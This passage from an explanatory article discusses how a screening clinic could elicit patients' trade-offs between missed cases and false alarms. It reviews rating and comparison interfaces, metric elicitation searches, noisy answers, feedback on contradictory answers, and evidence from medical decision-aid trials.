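The scores are also hard to compare. With the recommended interface, the researchers converted labels into numbers, from 0 for "terrible" to 100 for "excellent", while with the sliders people set the number themselves. People may rank a summary "excellent" more readily than they drag a slider to its end, in which case the recommended interface would score higher without producing a better summary. The software also differed between the rating and comparison interfaces, although the researchers checked in simulations that the versions performed similarly.

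Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the recommended list and the simple pair in either task. People who adjusted photographs felt their feedback was clearer with the list, by about 14 points out of 100, but those who worked on summaries did not. Ou and colleagues say the pair is better when speed matters. They advise against rating one version at a time in any task with repeated judgements, partly because the meaning of a rating can drift as people see more versions.

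The clinic could borrow the idea by asking patients to place all four settings on a line from worst to best. The distances add information that a ranking lacks. Patients with ratios of 20 and 28 would both rank the settings C, B, D, A. With C at 100 and A at 0, the patient with a ratio of 20 should place B at 84 and D at 37, while the patient with a ratio of 28 should place them at 75 and 70. These positions assume that people space the settings to scale. The work of Kaiser and Lepinteur gives reason to doubt that, so the order is safer to rely on than the distances.

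### "Equally good" and "I don't know"

A patient who finds B and C equally good tells the clinic that their cost ratio is 15, which is the most precise answer a pairwise comparison allows. But a patient who doesn't know which is better tells the clinic nothing about the ratio. If the interface has one button for both answers, or no button for either, the clinic has to guess which the patient meant. If the clinic counts all such answers as ties, every patient who was confused by the table will appear to have a cost ratio of exactly 15.

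In the text task in Ou and colleagues' study, people who had to rank summaries without ties clicked "I don't know" significantly more often than those who could give two summaries the same rank. Some of them had probably judged two summaries to be equally good and clicked "I don't know" because they couldn't record a tie. A slider's midpoint is also ambiguous, because people may choose it when they firmly believe something is average or when they have no view at all.

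Most software that learns from people's comparisons cannot use ties or "I don't know" answers. Of the nine methods that Ou and colleagues list, one allows for ties and none allows for "I don't know". In their own study, the software that learned from comparisons discarded both. A clinic that did the same would lose the ties, which are worth keeping even if the method has to be changed to use them.

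When a patient hesitates between B and C, a follow-up question can show whether they find the two equally good. The clinic improves one setting, for example by lowering C's false alarms from 150 to 120, and asks again. A patient who found B and C equally good should now prefer C. A patient who still cannot choose had not judged them equal. The improvement has to be large enough for the patient to notice.

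One objection to an "I don't know" button is that it lets people avoid a hard question, while the clinic still has to run the tool at some setting. The clinic can record that first answer and then ask which way the patient leans. It should also ask why the patient is unsure. A patient who didn't understand the numbers needs a better display, and one who wonders what happens after a flag needs a better description of the consequences. If a patient understands both and still can't weigh them, the clinic should accept "I don't know" as the answer and not turn it into a number.

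### Matching the form to the situation

The clinic has only four settings, so it can start with a pairwise comparison of B and C, then ask an exchange question over the same range. Other situations call for other forms. The matches below are judgements based on each form's strengths and weaknesses, not test results, and the times are rough estimates.

| Form | Suitable respondents | Suitable stakes | Time per person |
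|---|---|---|---|
| Stated ratio | Specialists who know the consequences and are used to ratios | Low, or as a cross-check when stakes are high | 1 minute |
| Rating | Large groups who only need to rule out bad settings | Low | 1 minute per setting |
| Slider | People who adjust a tool for their own use | Low, with errors that are easy to reverse | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Pairwise comparison | Patients and the general public | Any, with a second form as a check when stakes are high | 1 minute per question |
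| Ranking, with or without distances | People who can see and study all the settings together | Low to moderate | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Exchange question | Patients with an interviewer to help them | High | 5 to 10 minutes |
| Swing weighting | A committee with a trained facilitator, especially for several kinds of error | High | 20 to 30 minutes |
| Discrete choice experiment | A sample of several hundred people affected by a shared policy | High, for one setting that applies to everyone | 15 to 20 minutes, after months of preparation |

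## Choosing each question from the answers so far

With only four settings, the clinic can plan its questions in advance. The first question compares B with C, and the answer determines the second comparison. A tool whose threshold can take hundreds of values needs a rule for choosing the next question.

Metric elicitation infers a person's weights from their comparisons of confusion matrices. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) designed it to use the answers so far to choose the next pairs, so that it needs as few comparisons as possible.

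### Why preferences have a single peak

The method assumes that a person scores every confusion matrix with the same formula. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, write it as

score = *a*₀ · TN + (1 − *a*₀) · TP,

where TN (true negatives) is the share of all cases that the tool correctly passes, and TP (true positives) is the share that are hits. A false alarm takes a case away from the correct passes and loses *a*₀. A miss takes a case away from the hits and loses 1 − *a*₀. The cost ratio is therefore (1 − *a*₀)/*a*₀, and a person with a ratio of 10 has an *a*₀ of 1/11, or 0.091.

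The weight *a*₀ is also the person's best threshold, because the threshold formula 1 / (1 + *R*) equals *a*₀ when *R* is (1 − *a*₀)/*a*₀. So the method can find the weight by finding the threshold the person likes best.

With a ratio of 10, the clinic's four settings score 0.112 (A), 0.117 (B), 0.115 (C) and 0.101 (D), with the peak at B. Every ratio produces a single peak, because each lower threshold adds more false alarms per miss avoided than the one before. Lowering the threshold raises the score as long as the number of added false alarms per miss avoided is below the person's ratio, and lowers it from then on. If a person prefers the lower of two thresholds, the peak can't be above the higher one, so a search can discard every threshold above it.

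Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the curve has a single peak when the tool's probabilities are spread smoothly over the cases. With limited data, the curve has small steps, so even someone with a fixed ratio may give answers that seem out of order.

### Twenty questions for a ratio of 10

The version that Ali and colleagues used starts with all thresholds from 0, which flags everyone, to 1, which flags no one. In each round it divides the remaining range into quarters, which gives five thresholds, and asks the person to compare each threshold with the next. It then keeps the half of the range around the preferred threshold. The search stops when the range is no wider than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, it takes five rounds, because five halvings reduce the range from 1 to 0.031. The person makes at most 20 comparisons in total.

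Consider an invented tool that gives 1,000 people probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. At threshold *t* it misses 500*t*² people and raises 500(1 − *t*)² false alarms. For a person with a ratio of 10, the search goes like this:

| Round | Thresholds compared | Total cost of each | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 500, 594, 1,375, 2,844, 5,000 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 | 500, 461, 594, 898, 1,375 | 0 to 0.25 |
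| 3 | 0, 0.063, 0.125, 0.188, 0.25 | 500, 459, 461, 506, 594 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 4 | 0, 0.031, 0.063, 0.094, 0.125 | 500, 474, 459, 455, 461 | 0.063 to 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063, 0.078, 0.094, 0.109, 0.125 | 459.0, 455.4, 454.6, 456.4, 460.9 | 0.078 to 0.109 |

The estimate is the midpoint of the last range, 0.094, which corresponds to a ratio of 9.7. The ends of the range correspond to ratios of 11.8 and 8.1.

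If a person never makes a mistake, the algorithm needs only two of the four comparisons in each round. Comparing the second threshold with the third shows whether to keep the lower half. If the third is better, comparing it with the fourth shows whether to keep the middle or the upper half. In Ali and colleagues' printed algorithm, the answer to the last comparison never changes the range. A designer could cut the 20 questions to 10, or keep some of the other 10 to catch contradictions.

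The questions also get harder. In round 5, lowering the threshold from 0.094 to 0.078 avoids 1.3 misses and adds 14 false alarms per 1,000 people, which is almost exactly this person's ratio. The search is supposed to end at such near-ties, but people are also most likely to answer them inconsistently.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose that in round 2 the same person misreads the chart and picks a threshold of 0.25 over 0.125. The question was easy, since 0.125 avoids 23 misses for 102 extra false alarms, or about 4 per miss. The search now keeps the range from 0.125 to 0.375, which excludes 0.091. In each of the three remaining rounds the person correctly prefers the lowest threshold shown, but the algorithm can only narrow the range, so it stops at 0.141, a ratio of 6.1.

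If someone keeps choosing the threshold at one end of the range, the interface should repeat the question that set that end.

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their search tolerates wrong answers when the person finds the two confusion matrices almost equally good, but their proof does not cover mistakes when the person clearly prefers one. In tests on simulated respondents with known weights, the search recovered those weights almost exactly.

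Real people are less reliable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the comparisons within and across at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less stable when the comparison involved more trade-offs. If each of 10 decisive answers had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 35% of people would finish without a mistake. The kidney questions had eight features per patient, so people may make fewer mistakes on simpler questions about error trade-offs. A mistake also does little harm when the person values the two options almost equally.

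### Ten people and a cancer test

Ali and colleagues built what they describe as the first working interface for metric elicitation. It dealt with cancer diagnosis and used data from 699 tumour samples, some malignant and some benign. The researchers trained a model on half of the samples and counted its errors at each threshold on the other half.

The interface showed two confusion matrices side by side, with a button under each to choose it. Each matrix appeared as both a flow chart and a bar chart, the two displays that had done best in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. The numbers were out of 100 cases.

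Ten people took part over video calls, sharing their screens. They were 25 to 28 years old, all had degrees, and half knew nothing about machine learning. In the first phase, they learned to read the charts and answered practice questions. In the second, the search chose the comparisons, with a tolerance of 0.05. In the third, they answered 15 comparisons picked at random, without being told that the search had ended. The researchers then counted how often the estimated weight predicted the person's choice.

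| Weight on correct passes (*a*₀) | Cost ratio | Ratios within the final range | People | Agreement on the 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 20 to 63 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 7.0 | 6.1 to 8.1 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 6.1 | 5.4 to 7.0 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 2.0 | 1.9 to 2.2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1.7 to 1.9 | 1 | 87% |

All ten gave more weight to misses, but their ratios ranged from 1.8 to 31. The agreement scores look high, although the study had no other method to compare them with. Three people ended at a weight of 0.141, the same as the person with a ratio of 10 who misread one chart, so it's impossible to tell from the weight alone whether someone has a ratio of about 6 or made a mistake.

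In interviews afterwards, the participants could all say which error was worse, but none was fully confident about how many times worse. All agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than naming a number. This supports asking for comparisons, but ten young graduates are too few to show how patients or doctors would cope.

Ali and colleagues drew five guidelines from the study:

1. Start the flow chart with the true state of the cases and put the tool's predictions on the right. Participants had struggled with practice questions that ran in the opposite direction to the chart.
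2. Show only the flow chart, since after a few rounds people stopped looking at the bars.
3. Ask for a direct guess of the cost of a miss as well, to have something to compare the estimate with.
4. Show the percentage of real cases that the tool finds, in addition to the counts.
5. Describe what each error leads to, including financial and emotional costs.

Because the test half had only about 350 samples, some questions in the last round may also have had no right answer. Neighbouring thresholds in that round were 0.016 apart, and if no sample had a probability between two thresholds, both produced the same confusion matrix. An interface should skip such pairs. It should also let people call two options equal, which the two buttons did not allow.

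### Searching on a logarithmic scale

The final ranges in Ali and colleagues' study were equally wide when expressed as thresholds, but not when expressed as ratios. A threshold range from 0.344 to 0.375 covers ratios from 1.9 to 1.7, while one from 0.016 to 0.047 covers ratios from 63 to 20. At the clinic, a ratio of 20 leads to setting C and a ratio of 63 to setting D. The search is therefore much less precise for people who worry most about misses than for people who consider the two errors about equally bad.

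The search also cannot return a ratio above 63, because the lowest range it can reach is 0 to 0.031, with a middle of 0.016. Someone who considers a miss as bad as 200 false alarms gets the same result as someone with a ratio of 50. The original version by Hiranandani and colleagues, which represents the weights as an angle between 0 and 90 degrees and halves that range, has a similar limit. At the tolerance they used in one test, about 1.1 degrees, the search takes 28 comparisons, and the most extreme range it can reach covers every ratio above about 81.

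A smaller tolerance would help, but each extra halving adds four questions for everyone, including people whose ratio is already precise enough. Searching on a logarithmic scale, where 5 to 10 is as large a step as 50 to 100, works better. The interface asks about the midpoint of the range on this scale, which is the square root of the product of its two ends.

If the ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 1,000, the first question offers two settings that differ by 32 false alarms per miss avoided. Someone with a ratio of 10 refuses the extra false alarms, which narrows the range to 1 to 32. In the next four questions, the person accepts 5.6, refuses 13, accepts 8.7 and refuses 10.7, which leaves a range of 8.7 to 10.7 after five answers. The earlier search took up to 20 comparisons to reach 8.1 to 11.8. Much of the reduction comes from asking one question per halving instead of four, since each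 pair of settings directly tests whether the ratio is above or below a chosen number.

To ask these questions, the interface needs pairs of settings that differ by the right number of false alarms per miss avoided. A tool with many thresholds can supply most of these pairs, and the rest can be hypothetical. The clinic does not need this much precision, because only the ratios 4, 15 and 60 separate its four settings. The logarithmic scale suits cases where the threshold can take any value or where the designer does not yet know which settings will be available.

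It has the same weakness as the first search, however. One wrong answer still excludes the true ratio for good.

### Keeping every ratio possible

A probabilistic search never rules a ratio out. It starts with a prior, which assigns each possible ratio a probability. It also needs a model of how often people answer wrongly. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every ratio by the chance that someone with that ratio would have given that answer, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. It then selects the question whose answer should reveal the most about the person's ratio.

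Suppose a patient's ratio is equally likely at first to be 5, 10, 20 or 40, and people answer wrongly 10% of the time. The interface asks whether the patient would accept a certain number of extra false alarms to avoid one miss, and picks the number that splits the remaining probability most evenly. The patient's true ratio is 10, but the first answer is a mistake.

| False alarms per miss avoided | Answer | Ratio 5 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 20 | Ratio 40 |
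|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 15 | Accepts (mistake) | 5% | 5% | 45% | 45% |
| 28 | Refuses | 8% | 8% | 75% | 8% |
| 15 | Refuses | 32% | 32% | 32% | 4% |
| 15 | Refuses | 47% | 47% | 5% | 1% |
| 7 | Accepts | 9% | 81% | 9% | 1% |

After the second answer, 20 looks like the right ratio. The search returns to 15 because that question still splits the probability best, and the later answers outweigh the mistake. An interface should change the numbers when it repeats a question, for example by offering 60 extra false alarms for 4 fewer misses and then 90 for 6. Otherwise people may repeat an earlier answer from memory, even a mistaken one, and the calculation would count it as new evidence.

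This protection requires more questions. A perfectly reliable answer to an evenly split question provides one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. An answer with a 10% chance of being wrong provides about 0.53 bits, so the search needs nearly twice as many questions.

The assumed rate of mistaken answers can vary by question. In the choice model from discrete choice experiments, mistakes are common when two options are almost equally good and rare when one is clearly better. Under this model, the interface should look for a question where one option is clearly better under some plausible ratios and the other is clearly better under others. It should avoid questions where the options are almost equally good under every plausible ratio, because the answer would reveal little.

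The prior matters too, especially when there are few questions. Treating all thresholds from 0 to 1 as equally likely puts a 50% probability on a ratio below 1 and only 9% on a ratio above 10. All ten people in the study by Ali and colleagues had ratios above 1. Spreading the prior evenly over the logarithm of the ratio, from 1 to 1,000 for example, would suit a cancer test better.

### Inferring the ratio from single cases

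People can also reveal their threshold by deciding individual cases. A doctor who would biopsy a patient with a 12% probability of cancer but not one with 8% has a threshold between the two, which implies a ratio between 7 and 12. *Cooperative Inverse Decision Theory for Uncertain Preferences* (Robertson, Zhang and Koyejo, 2023) develops a method for this because people may find it easier to decide about a case than to compare confusion matrices.

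The method starts by treating all thresholds as equally likely. It shows the expert a case whose probability is the median of the current distribution, so the threshold is equally likely to be above or below it. If the expert flags the case, the threshold is probably lower, so every threshold below that point becomes more likely and every one above it less likely. Suppose the method assumes that 80% of answers are right and the expert's ratio is 10. The expert flags the first case, at 50%, and the next three, at 31%, 20% and 12%. The expert passes the fifth, at 8%, so the case after that has a higher probability.

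The algorithm printed in the paper raises the probability on the wrong side after each answer, which contradicts the paper's explanation. Anyone who implements it should check the direction of the update.

When answers are noisy, the method shows several cases with similar probabilities and takes a majority vote before updating. Robertson and colleagues compared it with learning from random cases, which wastes most questions on cases far from the threshold. Halving the error takes about twice as many answers with random cases but only a fixed number more with chosen cases, provided the expert's error rate stays the same.

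They tested both on 569 breast tumour samples, with simulated experts who could see some or all of the 30 features. After 15 cases, the average error in the threshold was between 0.048 and 0.063 with chosen cases and between 0.171 and 0.194 with random ones. After 30 cases, the ranges were 0.046 to 0.061 and 0.157 to 0.195, respectively. Choosing the cases clearly reduced the error, but an error of 0.05 is still large when misses matter most. If the true threshold is 0.091, estimates of 0.041 and 0.141 are both off by 0.05, but they correspond to ratios of 23 and 6.

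No people took part, so whether experts find single cases easier is untested. Their decisions may also reflect something other than the ratio. If the tool gives a scan a 10% probability of disease and the doctor thinks it is 40%, the decision to biopsy reflects a disagreement about the scan. Showing the doctor the tool's probability reduces this problem only if the doctor believes it. The method may suit content moderation, because a moderator can judge a post from its text. Patients can't judge scans, but a clinic could ask them, "If your chance of having the disease were 9%, would you want a biopsy?"

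### When adaptive questions lose their advantage

Choosing each question from earlier answers, which computer scientists call active learning, helps only if those answers remain a good guide. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the answers are not a good guide. They simulated people who compared pairs of options by weighing 3 to 15 features, and tested two adaptive methods against random questions over up to 50 comparisons. One method was Bayesian, meaning it updated probabilities as in the example above. The other always asked about a pair that its current estimate rated almost equally. They then measured how well each method predicted the simulated person's choices in 1,000 new comparisons.

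Some of the simulated people changed their preferences partway through, for example by ignoring every feature but one or adopting entirely new weights. Before the change, both adaptive methods beat random questions. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered its lead within 10 to 20 comparisons of the change. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they kept choosing questions based on outdated answers.

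The adaptive methods also had less of an advantage when their model of how people choose was wrong. Some simulated people followed if-then rules or used information that the method didn't have, and the more their reasoning differed from a weighted sum, the less the adaptive methods gained. The same could happen at the clinic. A patient who refuses any setting with more than 5 misses, then wants as few false alarms as possible, will choose C over both B and D. These answers look like those of someone with a ratio between 15 and 60, even though the patient is applying a limit and not weighing misses against false alarms.

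The Bayesian method still outperformed randomly chosen questions when people had fixed weights but made random mistakes, mostly when the options were nearly tied, but the adaptive methods had almost no advantage when people's weights varied from one question to the next.

These results matter because people often construct their preferences while answering. The first answers may be the least reliable, yet an adaptive search uses them to choose all the later questions. Keswani and colleagues suggest disregarding some early answers or giving more weight to recent ones. A clinic could start with a few practice comparisons that don't count. It would also be estimating a single cost ratio, which is much simpler than estimating ten weights, so unreliable early answers should do less harm there than in the worst simulations, although nobody has tested this with patients.

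### More types of error and more groups

A tool that sorts scans into healthy, slow disease and aggressive disease has three classes and six types of error, since it can mistake each class for either of the others. Hiranandani's doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), describes two ways to find the weights. The shorter method weights only the correct results in each class and needs one fewer search than there are classes. The longer method weights every type of error separately. It adjusts one weight at a time, holding the others fixed, and cycles through them until the estimates settle.

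People may also care about differences between groups. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo, 2020) divides this problem into three parts. The first part uses comparisons between tools that treat all groups equally to find how bad each error is. The second varies the gaps between groups to find how bad each gap is. The third finds the trade-off between fewer errors overall and smaller gaps. With two groups, the first two parts together take three times as many searches as the first part alone, and the third takes one more search.

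If every search takes five rounds of four comparisons, the totals are:

| What the person weighs | Searches | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 1 | 20 |
| Two classes, with gaps between two groups | 4 | 80 |
| Three classes, correct results only | 2 | 40 |
| Three classes, all six types of error | 20 | 400 |
| Three classes, all six types, with gaps between two groups | 61 | 1,220 |

The paper calls its procedure efficient because the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of error types. But at half a minute per comparison, one person would need about ten hours to answer the questions in the last row. Asking one question per halving would cut that to two and a half hours, which is still far too long for a patient.

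The procedure's mathematics also requires it to compare only tools whose error rates are within a certain distance of random guessing. A patient would have to compare tools that no clinic would use, and might well refuse to prefer either.

The fairness procedure also gives weights for error rates, and a designer has to convert these weights before using them as a cost ratio. The clinic has 19 healthy people for every ill one, so someone who gives the miss rate and the false-alarm rate equal weight treats one miss as being as bad as 19 false alarms.

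Some people may barely mind a small gap between groups but object strongly to a large one. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) can represent this preference as a curve by using squared gaps. The method estimates the curve by running the simpler search in several small regions and combining the slopes. The number of questions still grows in proportion to the number of weights, but there are many more weights. The researchers tested the method only on simulated respondents.

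When there are several types of error or several groups, a clinic would do better to spread the questions over many people, as a discrete choice experiment does. If it needs an answer from each person, it can ask only about pairs of settings it could actually run.

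## Giving feedback and letting people revise

When the questions end, the clinic has an estimate of the patient's cost ratio, but the patient hasn't seen it. Feedback shows people what their answers imply and lets them revise those answers. This can catch errors from a misread chart before they affect the tool, but it can also push people towards whatever answer the screen displays.

### Four kinds of feedback

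An interface can report the ratio that the answers imply, the errors that would follow from it, a contradiction between two answers, or what other people answered. For the screening tool, the messages might read like this (the other patients' answers are invented):

| Feedback | Message |
|---|---|
| Implied cost ratio | "Your answers suggest that missing one ill person is about as bad to you as 20 false alarms. Is that too low, too high or about right?" |
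| Resulting errors | "With these answers, the clinic would use setting C. Among 1,000 people, it would find 46 of the 50 who are ill and miss 4. It would correctly clear 800 of the 950 healthy people and raise a false alarm for 150." |
| Contradiction | "Two of your answers lead to different settings. Here they are side by side." |
| Other people's answers | "Of the last 200 patients, 90 chose setting B, 80 chose C and 30 chose A or D." |

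People find a bare ratio, such as "20", hard to judge, as the participants in Ali and colleagues' study did. They can more easily accept or reject the errors that result from it. The interface should show these errors next to those of a neighbouring setting, because 150 false alarms may look intolerable until the patient sees that setting B, with 60 false alarms, misses 6 more ill people.

Unlike the other kinds of feedback, other people's answers contain no information about the disease, the biopsy or the patient's own views. They may reassure someone with an unusual answer that others share it, but they may also lead people to copy the majority. A clinic that wants to show them should wait until it has recorded the patient's final answer.

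### When two answers conflict

Suppose a patient says that one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, then prefers setting B to setting C. Setting C has 6 fewer misses than B but 90 more false alarms, so this choice implies a ratio below 15. At a ratio of 100, the patient should accept up to 600 extra false alarms to avoid 6 misses. The conflict matters because the clinic would use setting D for a ratio of 100, but B or A for a ratio below 15.

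The interface should show both answers in the same units: "You said avoiding one miss is worth 100 false alarms. At that rate, avoiding 6 misses would be worth 600 false alarms. But you chose B over C, and C has 6 fewer misses and 90 more false alarms than B. Would you like to change either answer?" It should offer four equally prominent replies: change the number, change the choice, keep both and explain why, or "I don't know".

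The interface should treat the stated ratio of 100 as provisional until the patient replies. The patient gave it without seeing any totals, whereas the choice between B and C is close to the decision the clinic has to make. That choice could still be a slip, so the interface should present it again with the positions of the two settings swapped.

Some patients will have made no arithmetic mistake and will have good reason to keep both answers. One may have imagined a death when naming the number and a delayed diagnosis when choosing. This patient needs a clearer question. Another may believe that the clinic can't handle 196 follow-ups, and needs to know the clinic's capacity.

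If the software corrected the conflict without telling the patient, it might average the two figures. The usual average for ratios, the square root of 100 × 15, is about 39, which leads to setting C. But the patient chose B over C, and the stated ratio leads to D, so neither answer supports C.

Silent correction is common in tools based on the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare criteria two at a time and say how many times as important one is as the other. Software then calculates weights and an index of how inconsistent the comparisons are. *CritLens* (2026), a system for weighing criteria drawn from reviews, lets people fix inconsistencies in two ways. They can drag bars to the weights they want, and the system finds a nearly consistent set of comparisons as close as possible to those weights, or they can look for the source of the conflict and change the comparisons themselves.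 The automatic repair worked on all 117 sets of comparisons in the system's test, but people learn which of their judgements conflicted only if they use the manual method.

Revising a single answer can change the results substantially. *Specific Characteristics of Applying the Paired Comparison Method* (2009) reports that reversing one judgement among 20 to 30 criteria could change the consistency index by 7% and one of the final weights by 30%. Passing a consistency test also doesn't prove that the answers are the person's own. In a worked example, *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method* (2022) altered a set of comparisons until the last of four options came first. This reduced the inconsistency index from 0.448 to 0.045, well below the usual limit of 0.1.

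Sometimes the question format creates the contradiction. If a person considers misses three times as important as waiting time, and waiting time three times as important as false alarms, then misses should be nine times as important as false alarms. The method in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), which weights the criteria of a rubric, assigns the same ratio to every accepted comparison, so it would record 3 instead of 9 and rate a consistent person as somewhat inconsistent. The contradiction is real when someone ranks misses above waiting time, waiting time above false alarms, and false alarms above misses, because no weights can fit all three rankings.

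*Boundary properties of the inconsistency of pairwise comparisons in group decisions* (2014) describes full consistency as desirable "yet hardly ever achievable", so an interface that reported every small mismatch would interrupt almost everyone. The clinic can limit its warnings to conflicts that would change the setting. A patient who states a ratio of 16 and prefers B to C is so close to the dividing line that one follow-up question is enough.

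Controlled tests of contradiction feedback are scarce, and the nearest example concerns house prices, not preferences. *(De)Noise* (2024) describes an experiment with decision aids meant to make people's price estimates more consistent. Earlier psychological research led the team to expect that people would overestimate their own consistency and dismiss feedback that said otherwise, so they began with a tutorial showing participants how inaccurate their estimates were. A clinic can't do the same, because there is no correct cost ratio to compare a patient's answer with. It can at least word the message as a question about two answers instead of reporting an error.

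### What trials in medicine have found

The best evidence on feedback comes from decision aids, which help patients choose between treatments or tests. Many include a values clarification exercise, which helps people work out what matters to them. Researchers often measure whether the final choice fits the person's stated values. They also measure decisional conflict, a questionnaire score for how unsure people feel about the decision.

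*Effects of Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods* (Witteman, Gavaruzzi and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 20 evaluations of values clarification exercises. The most promising feature was showing people the implications of their values, for example by displaying how well each treatment fits those values. This pattern needed further testing, because the outcomes varied too much to pool and only three evaluations measured whether people's choices fitted their values.

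In *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020) tested 11 strategies in six online experiments. Participants imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Listing pros and cons or rating what mattered made people feel less conflicted, but their choices fitted their values no better. Models that showed people which operation fitted their values led to choices that fitted those values better, and also made people feel less conflicted where the researchers measured it.

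The largest experiment, with 2,033 people, separated two features. Participants first said whether they would rather die or live with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. One operation carried a 4% chance of a colostomy and the other an additional 4% chance of death. Before choosing, most participants used two sliders to show how much they valued avoiding each outcome. In some versions, moving one slider up moved the other down, which made the trade-off visible. In some, two bars showed how well each operation fitted the settings. Preliminary results were as follows:

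| Exercise | Choices that conflicted with the first answer |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Sliders only | 23% |
| Sliders with the trade-off | 17% |
| Sliders with the fit of each operation | 18% |
| Sliders with both | 14% |

If the groups were about equal in size, the gap between plain sliders and the full version could plausibly be from 4 to 14 percentage points. The gap between having one feature and having both could be due to chance. The risks were equal, so people only had to know which outcome was worse. A clinic's patients also have to judge how many times worse it is, and no one has shown that the same bars would help them do so.

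*Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) pooled randomised trials from a set of 33 articles. Across 11 trials, about 4 fewer people in 100 made a choice that conflicted with their values when they used an exercise to clarify them (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). Across 14 trials, decisional conflict was 0.20 standard deviations lower, a small effect. Exercises that calculate how well each option fits a person's values were significantly better than the others at helping people make choices that fitted their values.

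However, when Witteman and colleagues divided the same trials by whether the exercise showed people the implications of their values, they found no significant difference. They also found none when they divided the trials by whether the exercise made people face trade-offs. The case for showing people how well the options fit their values therefore rests mainly on the experiments that varied this directly. Five studies compared exercises with each other, and their results favoured showing the fit.

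Telling people only what mattered most to them may have less effect on how they feel. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) asked 282 people with a current or past cancer other than lung cancer to imagine choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. One group compared 12 pairs of treatments, then saw which features had mattered most in their answers, but not which treatment fitted them. They felt no less conflicted and no clearer about their values than people who did no values exercise. Their choices fitted their values better, but the researchers devised that measure after collecting the data and calculated people's values differently in the two groups.

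The newest review, *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification* by van Til, Peay and colleagues, reaches no firmer conclusion. It includes 50 studies found in an April 2023 search, 13 of them experiments, and describes the evidence on effectiveness as "limited and mixed". In 45 of the studies, people received personalised information about their preferences, so there are few studies without it for comparison. There is even less evidence on showing people how others answered. The closest method that Witteman and colleagues list in 2021 has people watch several characters make a decision and pick one they identify with, but none of the trials they included tested it.

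These trials support having the clinic show patients the errors at the setting that fits their answers. They also give the clinic a reason not to judge the interface by patients' confidence. Pros and cons lists raised confidence without improving choices, and the 2016 review points out that low decisional conflict may mean a person hasn't noticed the trade-off.

### When people reject what the model implies

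Feedback can also reveal that the formula behind it is wrong. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) studied how a German university could supply its campus with carbon-free energy. They used an optimisation model to generate 691 possible systems and evaluated them with multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option on several objectives and combines the scores using a person's weights. The 11 objectives included running costs, land use and exposure to price changes. Eleven stakeholders, one of them a pair who answered together, gave their weights by swing weighting.

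The additive model, the simplest way to combine the scores, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. It implies that a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another, just as a fixed cost ratio implies that enough avoided false alarms can make up for a miss. To test this, Bergup and colleagues showed stakeholders hypothetical systems with different strengths and asked whether the systems were equally good overall. The stakeholders largely rejected this implication, although the article doesn't give the number who did.

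The researchers therefore used a more general formula. For two objectives with scores *v*₁ and *v*₂ between 0 and 1, the total is

(*w*₁*v*₁^γ + *w*₂*v*₂^γ)^(1/γ).

When γ is 1, this is the additive model. The researchers set γ to 0.2, which penalises options that do very badly on any objective. In the clinic example, the best setting on each error scores 1 and the worst scores 0. For a patient with a ratio of 70, avoiding all 19 misses between A and D is worth 1,330 false alarms. The range of false alarms is 310, so the weights are 0.81 for misses and 0.19 for false alarms.

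| Setting | Score on misses | Score on false alarms | Total with γ = 1 | Total with γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.35 |

With the additive model, D is narrowly the best setting. With γ at 0.2 and the same weights, C is far ahead, because D has the most false alarms on the list. (Adding an even worse setting to the list would raise D's score, a weakness of this formula.)

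Under the second formula, the patient's trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on the setting. For small changes around setting B, one miss is as bad as about 105 false alarms, while around C it is as bad as about 52. The threshold formula can't represent this because it needs a single ratio. The second formula also changes how points from swing weighting convert to weights. Suppose a patient gives 100 points to the full cut in misses and 50 to the full cut in false alarms, based on how good each improvement would be by itself. The additive model converts these points to weights of 0.67 and 0.33. With γ at 0.2, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47.

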